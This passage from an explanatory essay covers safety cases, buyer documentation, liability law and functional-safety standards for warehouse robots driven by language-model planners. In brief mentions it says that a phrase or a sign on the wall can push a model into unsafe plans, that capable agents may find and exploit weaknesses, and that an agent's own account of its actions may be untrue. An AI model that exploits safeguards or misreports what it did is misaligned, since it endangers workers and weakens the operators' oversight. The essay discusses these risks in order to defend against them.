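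None of the smaller claims is that the language model plans safely, but the top claim still depends on the model's behavior because it assumes 500 demands a year. If a model update raised that number tenfold, the top claim would fail even though every certificate and test result remained valid. The log of demands would show the increase, so an assessor should probably ask for it first.

Safety cases can also go wrong because the people who write them want a particular answer. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An owner can reduce this risk by paying someone to look for defeaters (reasons the safety case might be wrong),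 ideally someone who loses nothing if the robots stay switched off.

### What a buyer can demand

A warehouse that rents a model over the internet has to rely on documents. Under the Machinery Regulation, a buyer receives the machine's instructions and its declaration of conformity, but the detailed technical file is for the authorities. The buyer has to obtain anything more by contract, before paying. Useful documents include:

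- a diagram of every route by which the model's output can reach a motor or valve
- the certificate for each protective device, along with the manual that lists the conditions under which it is valid
- the assumptions behind any proof, such as the accuracy of the scanner and the grip of the floor
- test records that include the failures, who or what stood in the robot's path, and which software version was running
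- the hazard analysis, with a list of the hazards that the supplier left to the owner
- a procedure for stopping and moving the machine when the model is unavailable

CISA and its partners also say that a supplier should describe its product's AI features, list the software in the product, and disclose where the model runs. The supplier should tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Buyers should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and should keep the power to disable AI features. For the warehouse, the most valuable contract clause might be a right to refuse updates until the staff have repeated their tests.

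European law gives some companies in the supply chain more leverage. If a company substantially modifies a high-risk AI system and so becomes its legal provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that the amendment specifies fines for failing to cooperate. This duty helps the new provider, but a warehouse that merely uses the robot would have to ask that provider to pass the information on.

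Some documents are weaker evidence than they look. Safety benchmarks test the model, usually in simulated homes, so a high score doesn't show that the braking layer works at the buyer's site. A certificate for a scanner doesn't cover the program that uses its readings. The planner's own log isn't independent evidence of what happened, so the buyer should also get logs from the motor controller and the scanner. The TechRadar piece similarly advises companies to treat a software agent's account of its own actions as a claim and to keep independent records that the agent can't access.

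### Who is liable

CISA and its partners write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but they don't specify which humans. For example, they don't say who is responsible if the scanner overstates a distance by 0.4 metres, the speed filter then permits too high a speed, and the robot breaks a worker's leg.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects even if they weren't careless. The worker could claim against the manufacturer of the robot and the maker of a defective component, such as the scanner. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates under its control. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses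 or if the product broke mandatory safety rules. The companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but they can't remove the worker's rights.

Who is liable depends a good deal on the documents above. If the scanner's manual promised readings within 0.1 metres, its maker is likely to be liable. If the manual warned of errors up to 0.4 metres and the filter did not allow for them, the filter's designer is at fault. If the warehouse ran the robots on wet floors against the instructions, or substantially modified the machine by installing its own planner, much of the liability may move to the warehouse.

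The model's developer may be the hardest to hold liable. The robot had a guardrail because everyone in the chain knew that the model would sometimes propose bad plans, so it would be difficult to show that one bad plan made the model defective. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

In most of the United States, an injured employee receives workers' compensation and usually can't sue the employer, but can sue the manufacturer under state law. U.S. courts have decided few cases about whether software counts as a product, and even fewer about language models that run machines, so it is uncertain how they would rule.

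### Do existing standards already contain the risk?

Many safety engineers would say that a language model is just another unreliable controller, and that the existing standards were written for unreliable controllers. Factories have long run robots on control programs that nobody verified to a high standard, and have kept people safe with fences, interlocks and certified scanners that work whatever the program does. Plants likewise divide their networks into zones and keep the shutdown system separate.

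This is largely right when a separate device can measure the hazard and the site's owner controls who comes in. A locked fence around the warehouse robot protects as well against a bad plan from a language model as against a bug in ordinary code.

But the standards also make assumptions about the controller that may not hold for a language model. Engineers estimate how often the protective system will have to act, and expect that rate to stay fairly steady until someone changes the machine. With a language model, the rate can rise because of an update, a new phrase or a sign on the wall. Hazard analysis starts from the machine's intended use, but a general-purpose planner will accept tasks that nobody listed. Functional safety also treats faults as accidental, whereas NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect highly capable agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. The planners in most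 robots today are probably less capable than the agents described in that guidance, but suppliers can replace a planner with a stronger one overnight.

Zoning can also fail for the more ordinary reason that owners buy these robots to work among people, outside the fence. The scanner and the braking program then have to protect people in place of the fence, but they can't recognise hazards such as a cup of boiling water or a blocked fire exit. No current functional-safety standard specifies how much evidence from a language model would be enough for those hazards.
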